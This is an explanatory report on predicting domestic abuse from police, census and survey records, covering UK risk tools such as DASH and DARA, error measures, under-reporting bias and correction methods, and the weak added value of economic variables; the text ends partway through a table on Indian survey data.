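# Predicting domestic abuse from demographic and economic records: proxy variables, fairness and accountability

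## What the models predict and how their errors are counted

Domestic abuse is violence, threats or controlling behaviour between partners, former partners or family members. Intimate partner violence is domestic abuse between current or former partners, and it makes up most of what the police see. Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022), in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment*, point out that about a quarter of the domestic abuse cases British police handle involve other relatives, such as teenagers who attack a parent.

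Police in England and Wales cannot give every domestic abuse victim the same protection. *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools*, a 2025 statement from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), reports more than 400,000 recorded incidents a year, around a fifth of all recorded crime. Officers therefore sort cases by risk, and since 2009 most forces have used a questionnaire to do so. Researchers have since proposed statistical models that use records police already hold. These models use input variables, which are recorded facts such as age, postcode or past charges, to calculate a risk score, which is an estimate of how likely a particular outcome is. The outcome is a recorded event that the model's builders choose in advance, such as a serious assault within a year.

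### Repeat abuse, unreported abuse and maps

Most published work predicts repeat abuse, specifically whether a victim will come to serious harm in the months after police attend and record an incident. The police can later check the prediction against their own records. Some of these models follow the suspect instead of the victim. Yu, Molero and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Validation of a Prediction Tool for Reoffending Risk*, used data on 27,456 people arrested in Sweden for domestic violence. Their tools predicted violent reoffending in general well, but further domestic violence only modestly.

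Screening people who have never reported abuse is harder. A clinic or social services department would need an outcome from a source other than police records, such as a survey or medical notes. The possible gain is large, because 79 per cent of victims do not report abuse, according to survey evidence cited by Turner and colleagues. But the most useful inputs in the police models, the dates and number of earlier incidents, do not exist for these people, so predictions would have to rely more on personal and economic details.

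Some analysts estimate how much abuse occurs in each neighbourhood, which can help a council decide where to put a refuge or an outreach worker. A high rate in a neighbourhood is only weak evidence about any one household there. However, area figures are sometimes used to score individuals. The partner-violence model of Turner and colleagues uses as an input the number of domestic abuse incidents in the surrounding small census area over the previous two years.

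### Judgement, points and machine learning

There are broadly three ways to grade a case. With professional judgement, an officer or social worker weighs up what they have seen and heard. A points-based form gives each answer a fixed value and adds up the total. One example is the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment, whose 13 items frontline police can complete at the scene. In machine learning, a computer program works out how much weight to give each piece of information from thousands of past cases whose outcome is known. Of the six machine-learning methods that Turner and colleagues compared, the best was logistic regression, which is in effect a long points-based form whose points are calculated from past cases. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

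DASH, the Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour-Based Violence assessment, combines a points count with an officer's judgement. The officer asks the victim 27 questions about topics such as injury, fear, pregnancy, strangulation, money troubles and the abuser's criminal record, and records each answer as "yes", "no" or "not known". Every "yes" counts equally, and guidance suggests 14 as the threshold for high risk, but the officer decides the final grade of standard, medium or high and can depart from the count. A high grade should lead to a multi-agency risk assessment conference, where several services agree a safety plan for the victim and a plan for managing the perpetrator.

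Myhill, Hohl and Johnson (2023), in *The ‘officer effect’ in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, found that victims' recorded answers depended partly on which officer asked the questions. The effect was strongest for questions about controlling and coercive behaviour and weakest for physical injury, which an officer can usually see.

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, found similar inconsistency when it reviewed DASH in 2015, and developed the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA) in response. DARA has 18 questions, after which the officer still judges the risk as standard, medium or high. The questions are more open, and are intended to reveal patterns of control that a tick-box form misses. DARA is a shorter and better-designed interview than DASH, but it doesn't use a statistical model to grade risk.

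DARA has only partly replaced DASH. It launched nationally in November 2022, according to the College of Policing's *Risk and vulnerability* guidance. The College's *Risks and vulnerabilities*, in a version printed in May 2026, tells officers to use DARA for the first assessment. Specialist officers may still use DASH for a second assessment, and most partner agencies use DASH throughout. In August 2025, the BBC's *Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says* reported that 20 of the 39 UK forces that answered its requests were still using DASH.

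### Ten thousand cases

Claims that a form works, or that a model outperforms it, depend on a few error measures. Turner and colleagues, for example, tested their model on the files of one large UK police force. In 3.6 per cent of partner-violence cases, the police recorded serious harm to the same victim within a year. This is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. Officers graded about 4.2 per cent of cases as high risk, so the researchers set the model's threshold (the score above which a case counts as high risk) to flag the same share.

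In 10,000 cases, those rates give 360 victims who suffer recorded serious harm and 9,640 who do not. If the model and officers each flag 420 cases, the model flags about 69 of the 360 victims, and officers flag about 13, based on the published figures.

| Of 10,000 partner-violence cases | Model | Officers using DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, serious harm followed | 69 | 13 |
| Flagged, no serious harm recorded | 351 | 407 |
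| Not flagged, serious harm followed | 291 | 347 |
| Not flagged, no serious harm recorded | 9,289 | 9,233 |
| True positive rate | 69 ÷ 360 = 19.2% | 13 ÷ 360 = 3.6% |
| False positive rate | 351 ÷ 9,640 = 3.6% | 407 ÷ 9,640 = 4.2% |
| Precision | 69 ÷ 420 = 16.4% | 13 ÷ 420 = 3.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 93.6% | 92.5% |

The true positive rate is the share of cases flagged among those in which the outcome occurred, and it is the rate a bereaved family would ask about. The false positive rate is the share flagged among cases in which the outcome did not occur. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the outcome occurred, and it matters most to the service that has to act on the flags. About one in six of the 420 cases the model flagged went on to recorded serious harm.

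The model's false alarms outnumber its hits by five to one, even though its false positive rate is only 3.6 per cent. That rate applies to the 9,640 people without the outcome being predicted, which gives about 347 false alarms, while hits can come only from the 360 people with that outcome.

The figures in the officers' column call for caution. A random pick of 420 cases would catch about 15 of the 360 victims on average, so a catch of 13 is slightly worse than chance, although other results in the same study put officers slightly above chance. The published rates are also inconsistent with each other. Turner and colleagues give officers a false positive rate of 1.9 per cent, which would mean about 183 false alarms, but 420 flags with 13 hits leave 407. Their figures are averages over 500 tests, each of which built the model on one half of the cases and tested it on the other. For officers,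 the variation between tests is as large as the average itself, which would happen if roughly half of the tests flagged nobody and the others caught about 27 victims each.

If this reading is right, the model identifies about two and a half times as many high-risk victims as officers do, and the published figure of 5.2 times is too high. In a force with 30,000 partner-violence victims a year, the model would identify 166 more victims than officers do at the published rates, or about 125 more on this more cautious reading. On either reading, officers miss more than nine in ten of the victims who later suffer serious harm. Turner, Medina and Brown (2019) similarly found in *Dashing Hopes* that, among couples with no police incident in the previous two years, officers had graded as high risk 5.7 per cent of the partner cases that led to serious harm and 3.5 per cent of those that did not.

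Some false alarms may be cases where a high grading brought protection that prevented an assault. Turner and colleagues accept that counting these cases as errors could make DASH look worse than it is, but they think the effect is small because officers flag few cases as high risk, and adding information on charges and other police action did not improve the predictions. Victims whom officers graded standard or medium and who then came to serious harm are misses regardless of this effect.

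### Why accuracy misleads, and what to use instead

Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that a method classifies correctly, and it is close to useless for rare outcomes. The model in the table is right in 9,358 of 10,000 cases. A rule that flags nobody is right in 9,640, or 96.4 per cent, but misses every case in which the outcome occurs. Turner and colleagues reported in 2019 that officers' gradings were 91.4 per cent accurate, while grading every case as standard risk would have been 94.4 per cent accurate. Almost all of the correct classifications are of people to whom nothing serious was going to happen, so a buyer can learn very little about a domestic abuse model from its accuracy alone.

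The true positive rate depends on how many cases the police flag. The Centre for Economic Performance (CEP) at the London School of Economics noted in a 2025 policy brief that some forces graded fewer than 10 per cent of cases as high risk, while others graded more than 80 per cent. A force that flags 80 per cent of cases at random will still identify around 80 per cent of future victims. True positive rates are therefore only comparable between methods that flag the same share of cases, which is why the table keeps the number of flagged cases at 420.

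AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For partner violence, Turner and colleagues' model reaches 0.748, so a victim picked at random from the 360 scores higher than one picked from the 9,640 about three times in four. Officers' DASH gradings reach 0.567. Good points-based forms score almost as well as the model. *The Factor Structure of Intimate Partner Violence Risk* gives a range of 0.65 to 0.74 for the Ontario form, and *Improving police risk assessment of domestic violence* (2023) reports 0.73 for a ten-item form from the Australian Capital Territory, although that figure comes from the same cases the developers used to choose the items.

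An AUC near 0.75 is respectable in this field, but it does not measure how many of a police force's flags will be right. The model in the table has an AUC of 0.748 and a precision of 16 per cent. Precision falls further as the outcome becomes rarer, even if the model is just as good at ranking, which is why screening the general population is so much harder than sorting police calls. If a health service used a model with the same true and false positive rates in a population where 36 in 10,000 people would suffer serious harm, then for every 10,000 people screened it would find 7 of the 36 and raise about 363 false alarms, a precision of under 2 per cent.

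A model is well calibrated if its predicted rates match the observed ones, so that 5 per cent of the cases it scores at 5 per cent have the outcome. This is separate from how well it ranks people. A model that gave every victim a score of 3.6 per cent would be well calibrated on average but could not tell anyone apart. Doubling every true probability would leave the ranking perfect but exaggerate every risk. Turner and colleagues found their model well calibrated overall but less dependable among the highest scores, where there are few cases. Nearly three-quarters of partner-violence cases received a predicted risk below 4 per cent, and only 0.2 per cent received one above 30 per cent. "High risk" in this setting therefore means that serious harm is several times more likely than usual, though in most cases still unlikely.

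### The dispute over DASH

In August 2025 Jess Phillips, the safeguarding minister, told the BBC that DASH "doesn't work". She said she would have to make the best of it until she could replace it with something that worked, and that the protection that follows an assessment matters far more than the score. By then, relatives of women killed after police had graded them below high risk were exploring legal action.

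Reporters and campaigners relied heavily on the finding that officers had put 96.3 per cent of high-risk victims in the standard or medium group. Reuters' *Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025) quoted it. The figure is 100 per cent minus the officers' true positive rate of 3.7 per cent, so it is uncertain for the same reason, and the true share may be nearer 93 per cent. The share was somewhat lower in separate data from Greater Manchester, where the CEP counted 1,917 repeat attacks and officers had failed to grade 1,702 of them, or 89 per cent, as high risk.

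It is less clear how much of the failure is due to the DASH form itself. Reuters described the case of Bethany Fields, whose former boyfriend killed her a month after she reported his threats. The police watchdog found that the officer who assessed her was inexperienced and unsupervised. It also criticised the form, because the "don't know" option makes it easier for officers not to follow up a possible "yes". SafeLives, the charity that helped to develop DASH, blames the way police use it. The statistical evidence suggests that the recorded answers carry little information. When Turner and colleagues used a model to reweight all 27 answers in 2019, the AUC for partner violence rose only from 0.544 to 0.596.

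*The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) Risk Assessment* (Caulfield, Gray and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from Wales. Researchers at Swansea and Cardiff universities, working with Dyfed-Powys Police, identified people who had committed a deadly or potentially deadly offence, such as murder, attempted murder or arson endangering life, and looked up the last DASH grading before the offence. Officers had graded 16 of the 62 cases as high risk (about 26 per cent), against 23 of 432 in a comparison group (about 5 per cent). The AUC was 0.67, in line with similar tools in other countries.

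This is evidence that DASH can provide some useful information in a force that applies it carefully. Dyfed-Powys had retrained its officers, had supervisors check the gradings, and set up a desk that gave officers criminal histories while they were still at the scene. The gradings therefore drew on police records as well as the victim's answers, so it is hard to credit the questionnaire alone. The comparison was also easy, because everyone in the comparison group had only one domestic incident on file. This left out the repeat but non-deadly abusers who are common in an ordinary caseload. Two of the four authors belonged to the force, which also helped fund the work.

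The study also doesn't give precision directly, because the researchers chose the size of the comparison group, but a rough estimate is possible. They drew the group from 9,201 eligible people. If officers had graded 5.3 per cent of them all as high risk, there would have been about 490 high-risk gradings for people without a deadly offence, compared with 16 for people with one. Precision would then be around 3 per cent, before counting the repeat abusers.

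Officers still missed 46 of the 62. Caulfield and colleagues argue that this does not prove the tool is bad, because when nearly everyone is in the lower grades, most deadly cases will come from those grades even if the risk there is much smaller. This is correct, and it applies equally to the 291 victims the model misses in the table. The team also built a five-question version with an AUC of 0.80, but they chose and tested the questions on the same cases, and they say it needs to be tested on a new sample.

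The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned SafeLives to gather views on how all agencies assess risk. Critics objected to the choice of a charity with a stake in the answer. The New Statesman (2025) reported the Home Office's reply that DASH was not under formal review. SafeLives' *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* (2025) also describes the work as "not a review or rewrite of DASH". The charity wants the government to lead a review of DASH, and to keep the form in use until a tested alternative exists.

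According to the NPCC in August 2025, the College of Policing believes that predictive models could inform decisions about risk, but that existing ones cannot yet replace the first interview with the victim. Turner and colleagues say much the same of their own model, which has information about coercive control only if an officer has recognised and recorded it. The government has begun to back digital tools for other purposes. Its December 2025 strategy on violence against women and girls includes the roll-out of a tool called V100, which Respect, a charity that works with perpetrators, lists among the measures for pursuing offenders.

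## Choosing the outcome: recorded abuse and actual abuse

A model trained on police files learns to predict what the police will record. If a man assaults his wife and nobody reports it, her case is labelled in the training data as one without abuse, and the model gives slightly lower risk scores to women in similar circumstances. Anyone choosing an outcome therefore needs to know how abuse gets recorded and how much of it is missing from the records.

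### Where abuse drops out

Some abuse goes unrecognised, even by the people who suffer it. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks people about abuse whether or not they told the police. In the year to March 2024, it tested new questions covering more kinds of behaviour, such as depriving someone of food or sleep, on part of the sample. With the old questions, the ONS found that one in five people had experienced domestic abuse since the age of 16, while with the new ones it found one in four for the same population in the same year, according to Elkin (2025) in *The value of ONS domestic abuse statistics*.

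Most victims do not go to the police. When the survey last asked about this, in the year to March 2023, 18.9 per cent of people who had suffered partner abuse in the previous year said they had told the police. *1 in 4 experience domestic abuse*, in Today's Family Lawyer, points out that the survey was still using its old questions, which left out the offence of controlling or coercive behaviour. The share of all partner abuse that reaches the police could therefore be lower.

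Even when abuse ends in a killing, the police often have no earlier record of it. In Spain, partners or former partners killed 47 women between January and 23 November 2026, according to the government figures in AIthropology Lab's *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026). In 34 cases (72 per cent), there was no earlier complaint against the killer. Complaints here include medical injury reports and action the police took on their own initiative, provided they reached a court. So VioGén, the national police system that scores the risk to women who report partner violence, probably never scored most of these women.

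When the police in England and Wales receive a report of domestic abuse, they decide whether it describes a crime. If not, they record it as an "incident". In the year to March 2025 there were 533,967 incidents and 816,493 crimes, according to the Domestic Abuse Commissioner's *3.8 million people subject to domestic abuse in the last year* (2025). A model that predicts only new domestic abuse crimes therefore leaves out about 40 per cent of the cases the police record. Domestic abuse is also not an offence in itself, so an assault or a threat is counted as domestic abuse only if an officer flags it.

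Recording rules change too. Until May 2023, the police had to record both crimes when a victim reported two by the same person at the same time and one was stalking, harassment or coercive control. Elkin links the end of this requirement to fewer recorded malicious communications and more recorded stalking and harassment, and adds that forces have applied the new rule inconsistently. A model trained on data from before and after the change could fit the effects of the new rule as if they were changes in behaviour.

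The records also do not reliably follow the trend in abuse. ONS's *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026) estimates that 4.7 million people experienced domestic abuse in the year to March 2026, up from 3.8 million the year before, while recorded crimes rose by less than 1 per cent, to 824,854. ONS thinks some of the rise in the estimate is real, although changes to the questionnaire may have affected its size. NCVPP's *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment*, from the national policing centre for these crimes, predicts that recorded crime will keep rising as officers get better at identifying and recording it. Scores calibrated to older records would then underestimate recorded crime, even if the amount of abuse stayed the same.

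Far fewer cases reach a charge. In the year to March 2026 the police referred 81,776 suspects to the Crown Prosecution Service, which charged 56,964. That is about one suspect charged for every 14 recorded crimes, though this is not a true charging rate because it compares suspects with crimes. Prosecutions led to 44,688 convictions. Another 16,416 failed, 7,599 of them for reasons such as the victim withdrawing or not attending the trial.

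The last loss occurs when the system classes abuse as less serious than it was. If prosecutors prosecute someone for coercive control but the court convicts them of a lesser offence, the Ministry of Justice's conviction figures include only the lesser offence, according to the ONS guide to the data. A model builder who defines serious harm by a list of convictions would miss that case.

### Four possible outcomes

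| Outcome | What puts a case in the data | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any new incident | Someone makes another report to the police | Unreported abuse, and the difference between a loud argument and strangulation |
| Serious harm | The police record an offence above a chosen level of gravity | Unreported violence, and most control that leaves no injury |
| Charge | Prosecutors see a realistic prospect of conviction | Abuse without enough evidence, often because the victim cannot support a prosecution |
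| Homicide | The police treat a death as a killing | All abuse that does not kill, and suicides that follow abuse |

These four outcomes are poor measures of coercive control, because each is a single event, while coercive control is a pattern that builds up over months or years. A man who holds his partner's money, checks her phone and decides whom she sees may never do anything that prompts a call to the police. The more he controls her, the harder it is for her to make that call, so a model that predicts new incidents could give her a low score. Myhill and colleagues found that even when a victim does speak to the police, whether the control is recorded depends heavily on the officer.

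Homicide is too rare for one force to train a model on, though it looks like the most objective outcome. Caulfield and colleagues found only 62 cases in Dyfed-Powys, even after adding attempted murder and other potentially deadly offences. Homicide figures also leave out suicides linked to domestic abuse. Black Country Radio's *Police report shows first domestic abuse suicide case involving under 18s* gives 347 deaths linked to domestic abuse in the year to March 2025, 85 more than the year before. Suspected suicides made up most of the increase, which the police attribute to better recording.

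A charge is the worst guide to danger, because it depends as much on the evidence as on what the suspect did. Counting any new incident gives a model plenty of cases to learn from, but it over-represents people who are willing and able to call the police. Serious harm is a reasonable compromise for a police model, even though police protection sometimes prevents it. This holds only if the builders publish which offences they counted and nobody reads a low score as evidence that there is no coercive control.

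### How unequal reporting halves a risk score

Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 people, and 600 people (6 per cent) in each group suffer serious harm within a year. In the first group, 60 per cent of victims report the harm to the police, and in the second, 30 per cent do. The police then have records of 360 victims in the first group (3.6 per cent) and 180 in the second (1.8 per cent). A model perfectly calibrated to those records gives the second group half the average risk score of the first, although both groups face the same risk.

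Testing the model on more police records will not expose the mistake, because they have the same gap. If officers visited 1,000 people picked at random from each group, they would meet about 60 future victims in each. A year later, police records would include 36 of the 60 in the first group and 18 of the 60 in the second, so visits to the second group would appear to have reached half as many victims. Comparisons of error rates between groups have the same weakness.

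Under-reporting does less damage when it is equal across groups. If both groups reported 30 per cent of abuse, every score would be less than a third of the true risk, but the ranking would still be right, so the force would send its officers to the right people. Unequal reporting changes the ranking, and removing the group label from the model solves this only if no other input, such as neighbourhood, differs between the groups. Unequal reporting can also inflate a score. Health staff, social workers and members of the public can all report abuse, so a family in regular contact with public services may have a higher recorded rate than a more private family with the same amount of violence.

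### Correcting for under-reporting

*Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson, 2024) cites an estimate that US hospitals correctly diagnose only about a quarter of partner-violence cases, and that the share varies between racial groups. The paper's method, PURPLE, estimates how many times more common violence is in one group than in another, even when neither group's rate is known.

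PURPLE treats the chance that a patient's file contains a diagnosis of partner violence as the product of two numbers:

*chance of a recorded diagnosis = chance that a patient with these symptoms is a victim × chance that doctors diagnose a victim from this group*

Suppose doctors record partner violence for 6 per cent of the women in group A who arrive with facial injuries and 2 per cent of those with other complaints, while the figures for group B are 3 and 1 per cent. Because A's rate is twice B's whatever the symptoms, the method treats the gap as a difference in diagnosis, with doctors half as likely to identify a victim in group B. Applying A's diagnosis rates to both groups removes that difference, so that only the frequency of the symptoms varies. If 10 per cent of the women in A and 20 per cent of those in B have facial injuries, the averages are then 2.4 and 2.8 per cent. The estimate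 is therefore that violence is about 1.17 times as common in B, although doctors recorded it for 2.4 per cent of the women in A and only 1.4 per cent of those in B.

This works only under three assumptions. Every recorded diagnosis must be correct. Within a group, doctors must be equally likely to diagnose every victim, whatever her symptoms. And patients with the same symptoms must be equally likely to be victims, whichever group they belong to.

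Shanmugam and colleagues first tested PURPLE on simulated patients, where they knew the true answer, and found it more accurate than four earlier methods. They then applied it to 293,297 emergency visits by women to a Boston hospital and to 15.4 million visits by women in a national sample from 2019. In the national data, violence was 2.44 times as common among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, as among other patients. It was 1.16 times as common in the poorest quarter of postcodes as elsewhere, and 0.87 times as common in the richest quarter. White women had 0.82 times the rate of other women, but the racial differences in Boston were too uncertain to confirm this. In the Boston data, women who were not legally married had 1.48 times the rate of others.

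The uncorrected diagnoses did not vary consistently with income, which suggests that doctors miss more of the violence against poorer women. A model trained on these diagnoses would repeat this error, which is the same kind as in the worked example above.

The insurance result needs more caution because the Boston file identified only patients on Medicaid or Medicare, and Medicare mainly covers people over 65. The Boston ratio of 2.65 therefore largely compares younger women with older ones. Shanmugam and colleagues accept that the chance of partner violence given the same symptoms depends on age, which violates the third assumption.

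Two checks test PURPLE's assumptions. A less constrained model, which lets the same symptoms mean different things in different groups, should predict diagnoses no better than PURPLE does, and PURPLE's predicted diagnosis rates should match the actual rates in every group. PURPLE passed both checks on both datasets. This does not prove the assumptions are true, because nobody knows which of the undiagnosed patients were victims.

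If the third assumption fails because symptoms carry a higher risk in the worse-affected group, by a constant factor, PURPLE understates how much worse affected that group is and can even identify the wrong group as worse affected. For example, if violence is 1.2 times as common in group A as in group B, but the same symptoms carry 1.5 times the risk in A, PURPLE estimates the ratio as 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 0.8, and wrongly identifies B as worse affected. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that any group the method identifies as worse affected really is.

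The second assumption is also doubtful, since a doctor is more likely to suspect violence behind a black eye than behind a headache. In simulations, violating this assumption caused only small errors in the ratio. But if doctors mostly notice injuries in patients from every group, the method compares the groups on violence that causes injuries and misses coercive control. Wrong diagnoses, which break the first assumption, also made the simulated results somewhat less accurate.

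Police forces could not simply apply PURPLE to their own files, because their nearest equivalent to symptoms is a history of earlier reports, and under-reporting affects that history too. If one group reports 30 per cent of its abuse and another reports 60 per cent, an earlier call represents more abuse in the first group, so the same history indicates a different risk in each. Hospital injury data would suit the method better, but PURPLE would still only estimate a ratio between groups and could not identify the individuals whose scores were too low.

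### Surveys have gaps too

A survey can provide an outcome that does not depend on the police, but surveys also miss people. The Crime Survey for England and Wales covers private households, so it leaves out care homes and student halls. Some people who take part decline to answer the questions about violence.

*Using machine learning to estimate the incidence rate of intimate partner violence* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tries to predict the answers of people who refused to say whether they had experienced physical violence in a 2010 survey of 23,597 married people in China. About 7 per cent had not answered. A model using 611 other survey answers classed 48 per cent of those who refused as victims, which raised the estimated overall rate from 4.05 to 7.10 per cent.

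That increase assumes that people who refused to answer were far more likely to be victims than similar people who answered. This is plausible, but nobody can check it from the survey. The model's published error rates imply that it would class about 31 per cent of respondents as victims, although only 4 per cent said they were. If people who refused were victims as often as respondents whom the model classed the same way, the overall rate would rise only to about 4.1 per cent.

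*Profile-Based Auditing of Domestic Violence Survey Selection Across South Asia* (Mullick, Nourin and colleagues, November 2026) used records of 796,374 women from the Demographic and Health Surveys in Afghanistan, India, Myanmar, Nepal and Pakistan. The model predicted selection for the surveys' questions on domestic violence, not violence itself.

Much of the selection follows from the survey's design. For safety, interviewers put these questions to only one randomly chosen woman per household. The only eligible woman in a household is certain to be chosen, while a woman living with two other eligible women has a one-in-three chance. A model using only the household's make-up and the country predicted selection with an AUC of 0.85. Adding each woman's own characteristics, such as age, education, marital status and number of children, raised it to 0.92. Wealth and housing added almost nothing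 after that.

The gain came entirely from India, which supplied 91 per cent of the women. In the other four countries, a model with the full profile did slightly worse than one with the design information alone. Some of the Indian gain may come from the survey's age limits. In India, only women aged 18 to 49 were eligible for the violence questions, but Mullick and colleagues counted all women from age 15 and did not include age in their design information. Age would then help to predict selection because the youngest women were ineligible.

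The Indian survey asked these questions in only 15 per cent of households, according to *Domestic Violence Data in NFHS-4 and 5* (Arnold, 2021). Interviewers completed them with only 14.6 per cent of the women the study counts as selected, probably because most of the others lived in homes where interviewers never planned to ask, rather than because they refused.

Across the five countries, 107,437 women, or 13 per cent, answered the violence questions. Anyone who trains a model on their answers should use the survey's special weights. The survey asks only one woman per household these questions, so without the weights women from large households will count for too little.

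### Missing relationship and ethnicity fields

Anyone building a model of partner violence also needs to know which cases involve partners, and police files often do not make this clear. In *Improving police recorded crime data for domestic violence and abuse* (2025), researchers at City and Lancashire universities tried to recover this information from officers' notes. They had 19,013 incidents from one UK force with a reputation for accurate recording, but could not use 26 per cent of them because of missing, duplicated or inconsistent entries.

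Researchers trained a language model to read officers' notes, which averaged 46 words, and classify the suspect in each as a former partner, a current partner or a family member. When the model classified every note, its precision averaged 83 per cent across the three categories, against 70 per cent for a simple keyword search. Current partners were the hardest to identify, because officers also write "partner" for former partners. When the researchers let the model leave the least certain 40 per cent of cases to a person, its precision for current partners rose from 73 to 91 per cent.

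This is a practical way to repair a file, but the researchers could check the answers only in cases where an officer had filled in the relationship. An officer who leaves that field blank may also write a vaguer note, so precision could be lower on the records that need repair.

Missing ethnicity data is harder to repair. Most of the victims with a recorded ethnicity were white, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected who had reported abuse or whose details officers had left out. They therefore could not check whether their model worked equally well for different ethnic groups. The same technique failed almost completely on fields where nearly every record had the same value, so it is unlikely to work for ethnicity. A police force with records like these cannot calculate even the recorded rate of harm for each ethnic group, so it has no starting point for estimating how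 much abuse goes unreported in each group.

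## Choosing the records: what residence, income and marital status add

Police files contain a lot about people's earlier contact with the police but very little about their finances. The personal details Turner and colleagues took from these files were age, sex and the relationship between the two people, with no income, job or level of education. A model builder who wants economic data has to get it from the census, which describes neighbourhoods, or from surveys, whose respondents may never have called the police. Such data is useful only if adding it makes predictions more accurate than police history alone does.

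### Ninety-seven inputs from one police force

Turner and colleagues started with about 350,000 domestic abuse incidents that a large metropolitan force attended between 2011 and 2016. They kept the 84 per cent that had identifiers for both people, the type of relationship, a link to any charges and an officer's risk grade. They also needed two years of history and a year of follow-up for each case, so they could make predictions only for incidents from 2013 to 2015. More than a third of the remaining pairs had several incidents, and they picked one at random for each pair. This left about 60,000 pairs of current or former partners and 24,000 pairs of other relatives.

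The outcome was recorded serious harm within a year. Serious harm meant a violent or sexual offence at least as severe as assault with injury on the ONS scale, which is based on the sentences typically given for each offence.

The researchers gave the model 97 inputs in six groups and fitted it by elastic-net logistic regression. With 97 inputs, some of the weights that best fit past cases will fit coincidences. An elastic net charges a price for every weight, by minimising this total:

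*misfit to past cases + a × (sum of the sizes of the weights) + b × (sum of their squares)*

The first penalty removes weak inputs from the model by setting their weights to zero. The second spreads the weight across inputs that carry similar information. The researchers chose the strength of the penalties by testing different values on part of the data. The partner-violence model kept 80 inputs, of which 15 had a weight above 0.1 or below -0.1.

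| Group | Inputs | Weights above 0.1 in the partner-violence model |
|---|---|---|
| DASH answers and officer's grade | 28 | Recent pregnancy 0.19; conflict over child contact −0.15; graded medium 0.12 |
| Other details of the incident | 12 | Abuser had drunk alcohol 0.11 |
| Domestic abuse history | 20 | Time since abuser's last incident −0.50; couple's incidents in two years 0.16; victim's incidents as abuser 0.15; serious charges between the couple 0.13 |
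| Personal details | 5 | Abuser is male 0.40; former partner −0.31; victim is male −0.26 |
| Area figures | 4 | Domestic abuse incidents in the small area 0.15 |
| Crime and victimisation history | 28 | Abuser's charges in ten years 0.23; time since abuser's last crime −0.13; victim's past victimisations 0.13 |

A positive weight raises the score and a negative one lowers it. The researchers put the inputs on a common scale, so each weight is roughly how much the score changes when an input goes from a low value to a high one, or from "no" to "yes".

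Three of the model's four largest weights are on personal details. But when Turner and colleagues rebuilt the model from one group of inputs at a time, crime history and domestic abuse history together predicted far better than personal and area details together. Sex and relationship type divide people into a few very large groups, and most people in every group suffer no recorded serious harm. The dates and counts in crime and abuse histories can distinguish between thousands of couples within the same group.

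Economic circumstances contributed least. Deprivation, house prices and daytime population density all had weights below 0.1. The model for other relatives kept only 17 inputs. None was an area-level statistic, and the seven with the largest weights all described past abuse or crime.

Other work on police models also focuses on police records. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police have published a description of DARAT, a tool still in development that predicts domestic offending in the year after an incident. The listed inputs are earlier incidents and offences, warning markers, missing-person reports, details of the current incident and DASH records, all from the police's own system. They include no income, employment, marital status or neighbourhood figures. CEP's *Domestic abuse* (2025) recommends screening cases first by machine learning on criminal history alone, then using a more sensitive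 instrument to identify the true high-risk cases.

### Causes, circumstances and recording

Poverty may be related to abuse even if the model gives it a low weight, and a variable with a high weight is not necessarily a cause. Unemployment, for example, might predict abuse because losing a job can lead a man to become violent, which would make the link causal. The link would be contextual if unemployment is common in places or at stages of life where abuse is more frequent for other reasons. People without work might also be in closer contact with services that report abuse, in which case unemployment would predict whether abuse is recorded rather than whether it happens.

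A contextual link between a record and abuse is as useful as a causal one for prediction alone, but a council that wants to reduce abuse by changing people's circumstances needs a causal link. A link that arises from how abuse is recorded harms both purposes, because it makes the scores reflect unequal reporting.

### Address, deprivation and house prices

A postcode links an address to a census area with an average of about 1,500 residents. Postcodes were missing for 5.9 per cent of the file, and Turner and colleagues filled the gaps with statistical estimates.

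The area figure that mattered most was the number of domestic abuse incidents there in the previous two years. Its weight of 0.146 means that the odds of serious harm (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) are about 16 per cent higher in an area with many incidents than in one with few. That would raise a couple's risk from 3.6 per cent to about 4.1 per cent. Some of this difference could be an effect of the area itself, if violence is more common there. But the count also rises where residents are more willing to call the police, and it presumably includes the couple's own earlier calls, which are already in the model.

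Deprivation is measured by the Index of Multiple Deprivation, which ranks areas of England on income, employment, education, health, crime, housing and living environment. Because it includes crime, the index overlaps with the police data. On its own, the index predicts recorded harm, which followed 4.3 per cent of partner cases in the most deprived tenth of areas and 2.6 per cent in the four least deprived tenths. The index's small weight suggests that the couples' histories already reflect most of this difference.

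The index also gives everyone in an area the same value, so a woman in a prosperous suburb counts as well off even if her husband controls all the household's money. A postcode can also stand in for ethnicity, a related problem discussed in the next section.

Either low or high house prices could be linked to more abuse, since low prices are typical of poorer areas and high prices make it harder for a victim to afford a home of her own. A single average price cannot separate these two effects, and Turner and colleagues' results give no reason to think that either is large once the model includes police history.

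### Income, wealth and work

Surveys are a better test of economic variables because they can measure each household's circumstances. *Opening closed doors* (McDougal, Dehingia and colleagues, 2021) used India's National Family Health Survey of 2015–16, in which 66,013 women who were or had been married answered questions about violence. After weighting, 5.7 per cent said that their husband had forced them into sex or sexual acts in the previous 12 months. The published percentages are enough to estimate the rate in each group of women and the AUC of a model that used only one variable.

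| Variable | Highest rate | Lowest rate | Estimated AUC alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household wealth | 9.1% (poorest fifth) | 3.1% (richest fifth) | 0.60 |
| Woman's education | 7.3% (none) | 2.7% (higher education) | 0.57 |
| Residence | 6.2% (rural) | 4.7% (urban) | 0.53 |

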